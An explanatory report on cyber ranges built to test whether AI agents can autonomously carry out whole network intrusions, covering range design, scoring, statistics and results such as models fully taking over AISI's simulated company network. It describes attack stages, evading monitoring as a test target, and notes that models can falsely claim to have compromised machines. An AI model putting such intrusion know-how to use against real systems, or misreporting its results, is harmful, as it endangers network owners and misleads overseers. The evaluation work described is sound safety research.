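# Cyber ranges and simulated environments for testing AI agents end to end

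## What is a cyber range, and why put an AI agent in one?

A cyber range is an isolated network of computers on which people can practise or measure attack and defence without touching real systems. A typical one looks like the network of a medium-sized company, with office PCs, file servers, a website and a database, but no real employees or customers use it. Armed forces, universities and security firms have trained people on ranges for well over a decade. More recently, evaluators have started putting AI systems in them.

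These evaluators work at AI companies, at universities and in government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which gets early access to new models so that it can report on their risks. They want to know whether an AI system could carry out a long, harmful task from start to finish, such as breaking into a company and working through its network until it controls everything. Trying this on a working hospital would be dangerous and, without the owner's consent, a crime, so they build a simulated target instead. For the same reason, others have built small water works, mock banks and shops, and social networks with no human members.

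### Agents, scaffolds and token budgets

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, step by step, to pursue a goal someone has given it. An agent asked to book a dentist appointment opens the dentist's web page, reads the calendar, fills in the form and, if the slot has gone, tries another, whereas a chatbot only replies with text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment written for governments, gives the example of Manus, a commercial agent that searches the web, writes software and buys things online. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes in its definition that an agent does all this "with little to no human oversight". This condition matters in testing because an evaluator who gives hints learns how close the agent is to succeeding, but not whether it would have succeeded alone.

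A language model by itself only produces text. The scaffold is the software around it that supplies tools, memory and prompts. It runs the commands the model writes, returns the results and keeps notes. The same model can run in a plain chat window or in a coding assistant that opens files and runs programs, and only the scaffold differs. A score on a cyber range therefore measures the model and scaffold together.

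Models read and write in tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a short word. The token budget is the limit on how many tokens a model may use in one run, and the run ends when they are used up, even if the task is unfinished. AISI has set budgets from 2.5 million to 100 million tokens for a single attempt at a cyber task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains that long tasks need more tokens than short ones, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and a failure may mean only that the model ran out of tokens. A score on a long task therefore means little unless the budget is reported with it.

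### Kinds of built world

A testbed is a working installation, often with real industrial hardware, used for experiments rather than to serve customers. A restaurant chain's test kitchen is a testbed, with real ovens and food but no diners. In computing, researchers used the DETER testbed to study worms, viruses and attacks that flood a network with traffic.

Emulation runs the real software, bugs included, on substitute machines, as when somebody plays an old console game on a laptop. Simulation replaces the system with a model of its behaviour. A flight simulator, for example, uses equations to determine how an aircraft would respond to the controls. The difference is important in security testing because an attacker may find a previously unknown flaw in an emulated server, while a simulated server has only the behaviour its programmers wrote into it.

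A digital twin is a model of one particular physical system, kept up to date with data from that system. For example, it could model the heating in one office building, rather than office heating in general, using readings taken throughout the day by that building's thermometers. A mock platform is a working imitation of a service, with no real money or users. Brokers' practice accounts, where beginners trade with play money, are one example.

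Most ranges mix these methods, and their builders use the words loosely. NIST's *Cyber Ranges*, a one-page definition from the US standards agency, calls ranges "simulated representations" of an organisation's network but allows them to include actual hardware and software. *Understanding Cyber Ranges* (2020), from the European Cyber Security Organisation (ECSO), an industry body, defines a range as a platform for developing, delivering and using such environments, because a copy of a network is of little use to anyone who cannot also change it and collect data from it. ECSO's definition is better for AI testing because an evaluator may need to run the same attack many times from the same starting state.

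### Office networks, machinery and the stages of an intrusion

Information technology (IT) covers office networks and data, such as email, payroll and customer records. Operational technology (OT) controls physical processes. Its lowest level includes the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves and breakers. In a waterworks, the billing system is IT and the controller that opens a valve is OT. The two used to be largely separate, but industrial plants have steadily adopted IT. *ICSrange* (2019), a simulated range for industrial control systems, reproduces this connection with an enterprise network of web servers and login machines at one end, controllers at the other, and several network segments between them. An attacker who starts in the office network and reaches the controllers can cause physical damage.

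Security staff divide an intrusion into stages. The best-known scheme is the Cyberattack Chain of the defence company Lockheed Martin, which Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, adopt for Google DeepMind's tests. It has seven stages:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker learns about the target.
2. Weaponization: the attacker prepares the means of attack.
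3. Delivery: the attacker gets it to the target.
4. Exploitation: it takes advantage of a weakness there.
5. Installation: the attacker secures a lasting presence.
6. Command and control: the attacker directs that presence from outside.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what the intrusion was for, such as copying data or stopping a service.

Penetration testers, whom organisations pay to attack their systems, use a shorter sequence of stages. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes it as reconnaissance, a break-in through something exposed to the internet, expansion inside the network, and a written report. Expansion usually takes the most steps. The intruder gains higher privileges on one machine, uses what is stored there to reach another ("lateral movement"), and repeats.

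Initial access is the attacker's first foothold, for instance one employee's working password. Many ranges give the agent this access at the start. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk, Ghanem (2025) said that the institute's ranges did so because attackers have many ways of getting in, and his team wanted to know what an agent could do afterwards. AISI had also cut back its own studies of deceptive emails, a common way in, because it considered the evidence for that risk already good. Granting access is reasonable, but a run that begins with a foothold covers only the later part of an attack, so describing it as "end to end" requires that qualification.

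### Where ranges came from

The best-documented early cyber range is the US military's National Cyber Range. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications professionals, the Comprehensive National Cyber Initiative, which the Bush administration signed in 2008, required a dedicated testbed for checking security systems. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed the range between 2009 and 2012. The University of Southern California contributed its experience as co-operator of the DETER testbed, according to USC Viterbi's *ISI to Help Build DARPA National Cyber Range*. In October 2012 the range passed to the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center (TRMC), which was to turn the research project into a service.

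In *Cybersecurity Test and Evaluation at the National Cyber Range*, Tamburello (2015), the range's deputy director, argued that some tests cannot or should not run on live networks because the consequences might be catastrophic. Others need a complex network that the tester can control exactly, restore to a known state and reuse. He compared the range to traditional weapons ranges but noted that the equipment on a cyber range changes rapidly. In 2015 the National Cyber Range could support about 40,000 virtual machines and run four events at once at different classification levels. It has since grown into a complex of several facilities, and TRMC's *National Cyber Range Complex* lists its work as testing, workforce training and mission rehearsal.

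In Europe, NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia organises yearly live exercises, including Locked Shields. ECSO credits the spread of ranges beyond the military to cheap virtual machines and cloud computing, which let a university or company set up a practice network without buying large amounts of hardware. It quoted a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that 15% of large enterprises would train their security teams on ranges by 2022, up from less than 1%. Because ECSO's members include sellers of ranges, the forecast is better evidence of the industry's hopes than of its size. By 2025 there were enough suppliers for ECSO's *Cyber Range Features Checklist List of European Providers* (2025) to give buyers a common set of features and terms for comparing them.

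Nearly all of this was used to train people or test products, and evaluators of AI agents found that what they could buy or borrow did not suit their needs.

### Why evaluators moved on from capture-the-flag tasks

Evaluators used capture-the-flag tasks before they used ranges. A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained hacking puzzle in which the player connects to a vulnerable server, overcomes its defences and finds a hidden string of characters, the flag. AISI began using these puzzles in 2023, when most other evaluations of AI were sets of graded questions. They suited AISI because it often had only a short time with a model before release, and a program can grade a flag instantly by comparing two strings. Public puzzles also come with a free human baseline, since people solve them in competitions and hundreds of contestants may have tried each one. But contestants publish their solutions,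 which a model may have seen in training. AISI therefore commissioned its own puzzles and paid people to attempt them to get a human baseline.

Secrecy did not fix the other weaknesses Ghanem described. Most puzzles ran on Linux servers, so they did not test agents on the Windows machines in an ordinary office or the specialised systems in a factory. Their networks were also flat. They had at most a handful of containers (lightweight isolated packages of software), all visible to one another, so one quick scan revealed the whole layout. A real company's network has internal barriers, and an intruder must work out what lies behind them.

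The puzzles also had few red herrings and required little patient reconnaissance. Ghanem attributes this to designers not wanting to bore their players. Yet an agent may lose its way in a long, dull search with false trails, or it may outdo a person who would have given up. Hardly any puzzle included monitoring, though Ghanem said the first thing he would want to check was probably whether an agent can avoid detection. Lastly, the goal was to find a string, whereas a real attacker wants to cause some effect, such as copying data out of the building or making a machine misbehave.

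Ghanem conceded that these limitations aren't inherent in the puzzle format. A designer could add a monitor, a few decoy machines, or a different operating system. He blamed habit, since new puzzles imitate old ones. His team still chose to build from scratch because it wanted all of these properties in one coherent network. Other groups have since made similar complaints. Liu and colleagues at Fudan University object that existing benchmarks often start from a service already known to be vulnerable, so the agent doesn't have to search for a way in.

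Ready-made ranges also had faults. Those for training people, probably the largest part of the market, tend to teach one security weakness at a time, restrict what the trainee can do, and leave little doubt about what to try next. This works well for teaching, but it removes the open-ended exploration that an evaluator wants to observe. Another small group of products dated from the early 2020s and suited reinforcement-learning systems, which learn by trial and error from rewards. Ghanem thought these were "over fit" to what AI could do then and left out realistic detail in the places where a language-model agent would struggle.

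Some tools generate ranges automatically by combining weaknesses from a collection. This produces variety with little effort, but the ranges lack a coherent story. In a real company, a document on one machine may describe a system in another department, and an agent that reads the document and draws the right conclusion has done something important. Random assembly seldom creates such links. Ghanem also attributed the shortage to labour, since the engineers who could build a convincing company network are busy defending real ones, which he thought was probably a good thing.

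The move to ranges fixed some of these faults sooner than others. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, written more than a year after the talk, AISI acknowledges that its ranges still lacked active defenders (people or systems that watch a run and respond to it) and that agents were not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. The property Ghanem most wanted to test was therefore among the last to arrive. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) think that relevant assessments will probably need active defenders. They add that such tests are much more complex and expensive to build, and that the outcome then depends on how good the defenders are.

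### Why test the whole chain?

Evaluators call an ability dangerous when somebody could use it to do serious harm. For hacking, Liu and colleagues state the question a range should answer: "Can current frontier AI systems autonomously conduct realistic cyber attacks?" Answering it requires testing whether a system can carry out a whole attack. *Introducing SOLVE+*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, calls a focused problem in one area of hacking an "atomic task" and notes that a full operation can take an expert weeks or months. Scores on atomic tasks alone do not show whether a model can carry out a full operation.

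Small differences in an agent's success rate on single steps can become large differences over a whole intrusion. Suppose an intrusion has *n* steps, an agent completes each with probability *p*, and one failure ends the attempt. The agent then finishes with probability *pⁿ*. With thirty steps, an agent that succeeds at 95% of steps finishes about one run in five, while one that succeeds at 99% finishes about three in four. In real runs, an agent can also retry a step or find another route, which raises its chances, or misread an early result and build on the mistake, which lowers them. Nobody can tell from single-task scores how these effects balance out, so evaluators have to run the whole intrusion.

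Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a working draft, separates three levels of test: a single task, a path of several steps, and a whole campaign with several possible routes and obstacles. It reports that models often do well at individual tasks but fail to put them in sequence or recover from their own mistakes. Irregular concludes that task-only tests underestimate the risk. The evidence seems to fit the opposite conclusion better, since a model that passes every task but can't combine them is less dangerous, when acting alone, than its scores suggest.

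Rodriguez and colleagues also want to cover the whole chain, but they do it largely with fifty separate challenges spread over its phases. They started from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in real attacks and looked for the stages that take attackers the most time, effort and expertise. They argue that these demanding stages keep unskilled attackers out. If AI made one of them easy, more people could attack, even if no agent ever finished an intrusion on its own. This is a good reason not to be reassured when an agent fails on a range. Whether a range or a set of separate challenges is the better test depends on whether the concern is an agent that acts alone or a person who uses one for the hard parts. Ghanem hoped that ranges would serve for both, with human volunteers working in the same networks as the agents.

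Whether an agent could complete an attack or scheme from start to finish also matters outside office networks. An attack on a power station succeeds only if the intruder crosses from IT to operational technology (OT) and then understands the physical process well enough to disrupt it. A fraudster must find a victim, win their trust, obtain a payment and move the money before the bank notices. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* observes that people increasingly entrust agents with high-stakes activities such as asset transfers, so some agents already have the tools needed for the last steps. It also reports that AI has become more persuasive. A campaign to sway opinion might consist of thousands of posts from seemingly unrelated accounts, each post harmless when read alone.

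In these cases, evaluators can't experiment on live turbines, customers' savings or a real electorate. They judge success by whether the agent changed something in the world, so the test environment needs a pump that can stop, an account that can be emptied or a population whose opinions can change.

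## How is a range for AI agents built, run and scored?

Designers start with a threat model, a description of who might attack what, and why. AISI commissions its own test environments partly because, according to Ghanem, it knows better than the organizers of a hacking competition which risks it wants to model. AI companies' safety rules already contain some threat models. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches the company's "Critical" level for cyber risk if it meets either of two conditions. One is that it can devise new attack strategies and carry them out from start to finish against well-defended targets, given only a high-level goal. A range that tests for this needs a well-defended network and a prompt that gives a goal but no instructions, and the designers can't supply the strategy.

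According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The intruder's goal is to gain administrative control of the research machines. AISI built the range with SpecterOps, a US security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security design.

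### Drawing the network

The network plan determines which machines exist and which can reach each other. Zero Energy has three separately administered groups of Windows machines, for the corporate, management and research sides of the company, so controlling one doesn't automatically give control of the next.

AgentCyberRange, the Fudan University benchmark, has eight networks of 15 to 23 machines each, divided into three to seven subnets (sections of a network with barriers between them). A few machines belong to two subnets, and an intruder has to take over one of those to reach the machines behind it. Only 43 of the 156 machines are on the intended attack routes. The other 113 are decoys or supporting services, like the many computers in a real office that are no use to an intruder. Liu and colleagues found that agents wasted many steps on machines with no weakness to exploit.

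The barriers also have to work as planned, and in Zero Energy one of them didn't. AISI meant the models to start outside the company and break in through the machines exposed to outsiders. A misconfigured router let them reach protected internal systems straight away, though without login details. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI calling this "a position of assumed compromise". The published result therefore covers an attack that begins inside the network, and AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version. The misconfiguration is a good reason for designers to attack their own range before they give it to an agent.

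### Virtual machines or containers

A container shares the core of its host computer's operating system, while a virtual machine imitates a complete computer with its own operating system. Containers start faster, and Inspect, AISI's software for running evaluations, already supported them. Ghanem's team could have added tools that imitate firewalls between containers, but he said it would still have had trouble running anything other than Linux and installing realistic monitoring. AISI instead used powerful servers with a hypervisor, which is software that runs many virtual machines on one physical server. This let the team lay out the network however it liked and run unpatched software fairly safely.

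Liu and colleagues instead built AgentCyberRange from containers on isolated virtual networks. These networks have internal barriers, so needing such barriers is not by itself a reason to avoid containers. The whole benchmark fits on one Linux server, and other researchers can download it and repeat the tests. However, it doesn't cover attacks on Windows domains, which many companies use to manage their staff's accounts and PCs. That is a large gap for an evaluator concerned with ordinary offices, and virtual machines seem worth the trouble in that case.

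They are not a perfect copy either. Some Windows protections run a small hypervisor inside the machine, which didn't work well in Zero Energy because the machine was already running under another hypervisor. AISI turned those protections off, so the range was easier in that respect than a real network that uses them.

### Operating systems, documents and defences

The threat model also determines which operating systems the range needs. A simulated factory, for example, may need real-time operating systems, which guarantee a response within a fixed time.

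The machines also need contents. In one of AgentCyberRange's networks, the company wiki holds login details for the source code repository, and the code there reveals a flaw in a program on another machine. An agent has to use what it finds on one machine to attack the next. None of the six AI systems that Liu and colleagues tested completed this route without hints. The systems broke into the wiki but didn't search it properly.

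This kind of content is slow to write, and even a carefully built range has much less of it than a real company. Zero Energy has no real users and none of the outdated systems that companies accumulate over the years. It also has no cloud services, which AISI acknowledged is unusual today.

Some of the Fudan networks change while the agent works. Some machines restart from time to time, so an agent that hasn't secured a way back in loses access. Antivirus software blocks suspicious files. In a few ranges, another AI agent plays the defender and reacts to repeated failed logins or noisy scanning.

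### A planted path, or none

A planted path is a route to the goal that the designers built into the range. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a sales page, offers ranges with "known completion paths" that come from intrusions its staff have carried out for clients. With a planted path, the evaluator knows that the range can be solved. The path also provides a list of steps, so an agent that completes only some of them can receive partial credit. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, has 32 such steps.

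Planting attack paths by hand takes a lot of expert time. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a way to automate the work with AI agents. Some agents draft an attack path and build a network around it, others try to carry out the whole attack, and the system keeps only the networks in which they succeed. This produced 1,148 ranges with 287 distinct attack chains. The checking agents get feedback and can retry, so they can probably solve some networks that an agent under test would fail. But the system discards any network that is too hard for them, so the collection may lack problems that would distinguish very strong models from strong ones.

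AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the Zero Energy range tests whether models can find and use an attack path on their own in a network that has been through a security review. The range has no planted path. In FrontierCyber, a similar test from Irregular, the model attacks current off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted weakness, to reach a goal that the evaluator can verify, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

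Success in such a test is stronger evidence of an agent's ability, because the agent has found something that the designers and reviewers missed, but failure is weaker evidence that the agent lacks ability. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed Zero Energy on every attempt, and from those failures alone AISI couldn't have known whether the model was too weak or the network had no way in. AISI could attribute the failures to the model only because two newer models got through. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would do so, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

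In practice the two designs overlap, because real software has flaws that nobody planted. Agents in the Fudan tests found several weaknesses that weren't on the designers' list, including a previously unknown one in a popular program. So an agent may solve a range by a route other than the planted one.

### One run, from start state to reset

Each run begins from a fixed start state. In AgentCyberRange, the agent gets a computer with security tools and the addresses of the machines it can reach from outside. Liu and colleagues gave every agent the same tools, with short instructions. They ran each model in its maker's own scaffold where there was one, so their results reflect the scaffold as well as the model.

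The agent then receives its task in a prompt. In Zero Energy, AISI gave the models only their objective. The Fudan prompt includes the objective, which is to take over as many machines as possible, but also an outline of how to work, a warning against spending equal effort on decoys, and advice that basic access to many machines is usually better than full control of one. An agent that follows this advice gets some help with strategy, even in the version of the test that Liu and colleagues describe as having no hints.

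The budget can limit tokens, as AISI's does, or steps and time. Liu and colleagues allow 500 steps and two hours. A time limit can penalise a model for reasons unrelated to skill, because the model's speed depends partly on its provider's servers. GLM-5.1, one of the models in the Fudan tests, used 111 of the 120 minutes on average, so the time limit probably ended many of its runs. Long attacks need far more time, and the fastest successful run on Zero Energy took more than five hours.

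A run ends when the agent reaches the goal, gives up, uses up its budget or hits a technical fault. The evaluator needs to know which, because the reason affects the score. CAGE, the software that runs the Fudan tests, records the reason each time. On Zero Energy, an infrastructure problem cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs, so AISI reported 11 successes in 11 completed runs. Liu and colleagues left out 12 runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused to attack for safety reasons. Leaving out refusals makes sense when measuring what a model is able to do, but they should count as failures when measuring what it would do for a stranger.

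CAGE also logs everything that passes between the agent and its model, in the same format for every scaffold, so researchers can review a run step by step. Ghanem pointed out that such logs also show defenders what an AI intruder looks like on a network.

After each run, the range has to return to its start state. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by building on a different model's earlier break-in. They present this as a real-world danger, because a system that its owner has only half repaired may be easy for the next intruder to break into. In a test, this head start would inflate the second model's score. CAGE gives each run its own copy of the target and cleans up afterwards. With virtual machines, the hypervisor can restore a saved copy.

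### Three levels of hints

AgentCyberRange repeats its tests at three levels of help, because an agent that fails may be missing only one thing, such as a map of the network. When the agent has to move through an internal network, it gets only the entry points at Level 0. Level 1 adds the layout of the network, and Level 2 adds the known weaknesses. In a separate set of tasks, the agent has to break in through web applications. It gets the address of the application at Level 0, the pages that contain flaws at Level 1, and the type of flaw at Level 2, with each level adding to the one before.

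Different hints helped in web applications and internal networks. Liu and colleagues counted a task as solved if an agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts, and averaged the results over the six AI systems. On the web applications, telling the agents which pages to attack raised the success rate by 12 percentage points, and naming the type of flaw added only 3 more. In the internal networks, the map added nothing on average, while the list of weaknesses added 13 points. So the agents mostly needed to know where to look in a web application and what was wrong with the machines in a network. A person using an agent could often supply this kind of information, so the Level 0 score probably understates what the two could do together.

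### What counts as success

The simplest score is a flag, as in the hacking puzzles. Zero Energy uses something similar, requiring the model to recover the scrambled form in which Windows stores the password of the research network's main administrator. Unlike a puzzle's flag, this string is one an intruder could use to take control. The test stops there, so it doesn't show whether the model could copy the research out of the company.

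On The Last Ones, AISI counts how many of the 32 steps an agent completes and marks some of them as milestones. The count shows progress long before any model finishes. It can also mislead, because the steps differ in difficulty and in how much they would harm a victim. An agent that completes 22 steps, about two-thirds of the total, may have done no damage.

Evaluators can also check for an effect on the range. AgentCyberRange asks the agent to leave a small file on every machine it takes over. If the task requires full control, the file must go in a folder that only the machine's administrator can write to. A separate verifier program looks for these files, so the score doesn't depend on what the agent claims. For web applications, the verifier checks for the effect of the attack, such as whether the agent has read a random string from the database. It then compares the page the agent attacked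 with the one on the designers' list, so the agent doesn't get credit for a different flaw of the same type.

A separate verifier is necessary because a language model can write that it has taken over a machine when it hasn't. *The Offensive Frontier*, by the US consultancy Booz Allen, takes the same position and scores models on network traffic and machine logs. Verifiers also make mistakes. Liu and colleagues warn that theirs may miss partial progress or valid routes that the designers didn't think of, and people have to check unexpected findings by hand. The files also make the task slightly unrealistic, since a sensible attacker wouldn't leave one on every machine.

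Automated reading of transcripts can fill some of these gaps. Ghanem's team uses graders to review what an agent did and summarise where it got stuck, which is useful when there are hundreds or thousands of runs. These graders are usually language models and can misread a run, so they are better for finding out why an agent failed than for deciding whether it failed.

### Thirty-two steps in a row

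If an agent has a 0.98 probability of completing each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, independently and with no retries, it finishes about 52% of the time (0.98³²). At 0.90 per step, it finishes about 3% of the time.

The same calculation can estimate the success rate per step from the completion rate. AISI saw a model, Claude Mythos Preview, finish this range in 3 of 10 attempts. If all the steps were equally hard and independent, that would correspond to a success rate of about 96% per step.

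The steps aren't independent, and an agent can usually retry one that fails. If an agent has a 90% chance of completing each of 32 steps, it has about a 3% chance of finishing them all. One retry per step, with the same chance of success, raises its chance of completing each step to 99% and of finishing all 32 to about 72%. A second route around a difficult machine helps in the same way. The chance to retry or take another route is probably a large part of why bigger token budgets improve results so much.

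Retries help less when failures have a common cause. An agent that doesn't know how a certain kind of server works may fail at it ten times in a row. In principle, an agent that succeeds at 90% of attempts on every step could finish anywhere from 0% to 90% of its runs. It would finish 90% if all the failures came in the same runs, and none if every run contained a failure. Retries are also riskier when somebody is watching, since each failed attempt is another chance to be caught.

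### What ten runs can show

When runs are long, evaluators often do only ten or so per model. The same agent's results can also vary widely from one run to the next. In one of the Fudan ranges, GPT-5.5 used a ready-made tool to attack a machine and failed, but on another attempt it wrote its own program and got in.

A 95% exact interval shows how much a few runs can establish by giving the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the result. If an agent fails all ten of its runs, the interval extends up to about 31%, because an agent with that success rate would still fail ten runs in a row about one time in forty.

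| Successes | Compatible true success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

A model that goes from 3 successes in 10 attempts to 6 in 10 may have improved, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that the change could easily be luck. Twelve successes in 12 attempts is much stronger evidence, but it is still consistent with an agent that fails one time in five. Ruling out a 5% success rate would take 72 failures in a row.

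The estimated success rate also depends on how the evaluator counts interrupted runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, so the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate has a lower limit of about 72%. Counting its one interrupted run as a failure would reduce that limit to about 62%.

These intervals cover only random variation between runs on the same range, with the same prompt and scaffold. More runs on that range won't show how the agent would do on a different network, so evaluators need to test it on more ranges.

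Liu and colleagues report both the average over three attempts and the share of tasks solved at least once in three. For GPT-5.5 in the internal networks, these are 32% and 44%. The share solved at least once is more relevant for an attacker who can retry, and the average is more relevant for one who gets a single chance.

### How long would a person take?

Evaluators often describe a task by how long a human expert would need to complete it. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a person 20 hours. If a range has a planted path, experts can estimate how long each step would take. But people who already know the path can easily forget the hours a newcomer would spend on dead ends. If the same people estimate every step, their optimism or pessimism may also skew the total.

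Timing people is better but requires paying skilled testers for days of work. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute timed experts on just over a third of its shorter, self-contained tasks and used estimates for the rest. Only six of these tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human times for those. Other experts might also have been faster or slower than the ones it timed. Times to first solve in competitions are biased low, because they come from the fastest of perhaps hundreds of players.

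AISI uses these times to calculate a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a given reliability, such as 80%. It left its ranges out of the calculation because it had only two at the time. Human time is a rough guide to how hard a task is for an AI. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly but easily complete others that people find hard.

It is even harder to estimate how long an attack would take on a range without a planted path, because there is no list of steps whose times can be added up. The evaluator would have to time experts attacking it, and they might never get in.

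## How far do agents get in simulated company networks?

AISI has run The Last Ones on successive generations of models, so its results are the clearest record of how agents have improved at attacking company networks. The range simulates a small company with weak security and nobody monitoring the network. The agent already has access when it starts, and the attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to complete control.

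*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on its ranges, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, the oldest, completed an average of 1.7 steps, which probably amounts to little more than mapping its surroundings. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, one of the newest, averaged 9.8 steps, less than a third of the total.

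In the best single run, the agent completed 22 of the 32 steps, which the paper equates with about 6 of the 14 hours a human expert would need for the whole attack. The agent therefore finished 69% of the steps but only 43% of the work, if human time is a fair measure of work. The ten steps it missed would take the expert about 48 minutes each on average, against 16 minutes for the ones it completed, so a step count overstates the progress of an agent that stops partway.

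In its April 2026 post on Claude Mythos Preview, AISI raised its estimate of the human time for the same 32 steps to 20 hours, without explaining the change. If the estimate for every step rose in proportion, the best run would now count as eight or nine hours of expert work instead of six. Because the estimate rose by more than 40% between two publications, it is too unreliable for fine comparisons, and the number of steps completed is a safer way to compare models.

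### What a larger token budget buys

AISI's paper also found that agents got further with more tokens, and that the relationship was log-linear. This means that each time AISI multiplied the budget by a given factor, the agent gained about the same number of steps. As a formula,

steps ≈ *a* + *b* × log₁₀(tokens),

where *b* is the number of steps that a tenfold increase adds. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens to an average of 16 at 100 million, according to AISI's later post. So *b* is about 6 for this model, and doubling its budget adds a little under two steps. The paper puts the largest gain between those two budgets at 59%, which fits these rounded figures.

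The paper points out that this kind of improvement requires no technical skill from the person running the agent. An attacker only has to pay for more tokens. But buying more tokens would not have been a practical way for Opus 4.6 to finish the range. If the trend continued, the model would need several hundred times the larger budget, or tens of billions of tokens, to complete all 32 steps on average. The trend might well not continue, because the later steps seem harder.

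AISI also found that higher token limits help newer models more than older ones. The Decoder, a German technology news site, describes an AISI chart on which GPT-4o's curve flattens early while those of the newest models climb steeply past 1 million tokens. Older models probably use the extra tokens to repeat an approach that has already failed, whereas newer ones try something else. Evaluators who keep token budgets small to save money will therefore underestimate the gap between generations.

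There is less evidence for large token budgets than for small ones. In the chart published with the April post, AISI averaged 15 runs up to 10 million tokens for each of Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex, but only five runs up to 100 million. It tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 only up to 10 million.

### The first complete takeovers

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI gave it ten attempts with 100 million tokens each, and it took over the whole network in three of them. It completed 22 steps on average, matching the best single attempt by any of the seven models in the earlier paper.

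The three complete runs raise that average a good deal. The other seven must have averaged about 18 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. So the new model's failed attempts apparently got only a little further than its predecessor's attempts, and the main difference was that some of its runs reached the end.

AISI also tested Mythos Preview on separate hacking puzzles, where it solved 73% of the expert-level ones. No model could solve any at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview finished 30% of long attacks, which is consistent with the idea that combining steps is difficult in itself. However, the puzzles and the range test somewhat different skills, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

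AISI then tested a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in its development. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to finish Cooling Tower, AISI's range for industrial control systems, which it did in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck, but the success on a second range makes a real improvement more likely. If the improvement is real, a score for "Claude Mythos Preview" is incomplete without the version, and a developer can make a model considerably better at hacking without announcing a new one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

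| Model | Token budget | Runs | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 10 | 1.7 steps on average |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 10 | 9.8 steps on average |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 10 | 16 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 100 million | 10 | 22 steps on average, 3 complete |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 100 million | 10 | 6 complete |
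| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 10 | 3 complete |

After the first complete runs, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once somebody had given it access to the network. The institute also warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish the strongest models from one another. Its short tasks were also becoming too easy. When AISI removed the usual cap of 2.5 million tokens, models succeeded so often that it could no longer calculate a time horizon for them.

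Open-weight models, which anybody can download and run without the maker's safeguards, trail closed models by some months. On 70 of AISI's short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. Opus 4.6's record suggests that a model at that level can complete about half of The Last Ones. Open models may already have passed that level. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for AI, discusses a joint assessment that AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published on 23 July 2026. It concludes that autonomous end-to-end intrusion into weakly defended company networks is no longer limited to a few closed models.

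### Lower scores on an open benchmark

The results from AgentCyberRange, the Fudan University benchmark from June 2026, are less alarming. Liu and colleagues ran six AI systems three times each. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding assistant Codex, did best in both parts of the benchmark. On average, it exploited 16.1% of 110 flaws in 15 real web applications and took 31.7% of the targets in the internal networks.

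| System | Web flaws exploited, average | Internal targets taken, average | Internal targets taken at least once in three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 16.1% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 14.5% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max in Qwen Code | 12.4% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code | 8.2% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 in Claude Code | 8.2% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
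| Kimi-2.6 in Kimi Code | 3.0% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

The internal score counts targets across all eight networks, not networks fully taken over. The percentages suggest there were 41 targets, so GPT-5.5 captured about 13 in an average attempt. The best agents took over almost every machine in some networks and got no further than the entry point in others.

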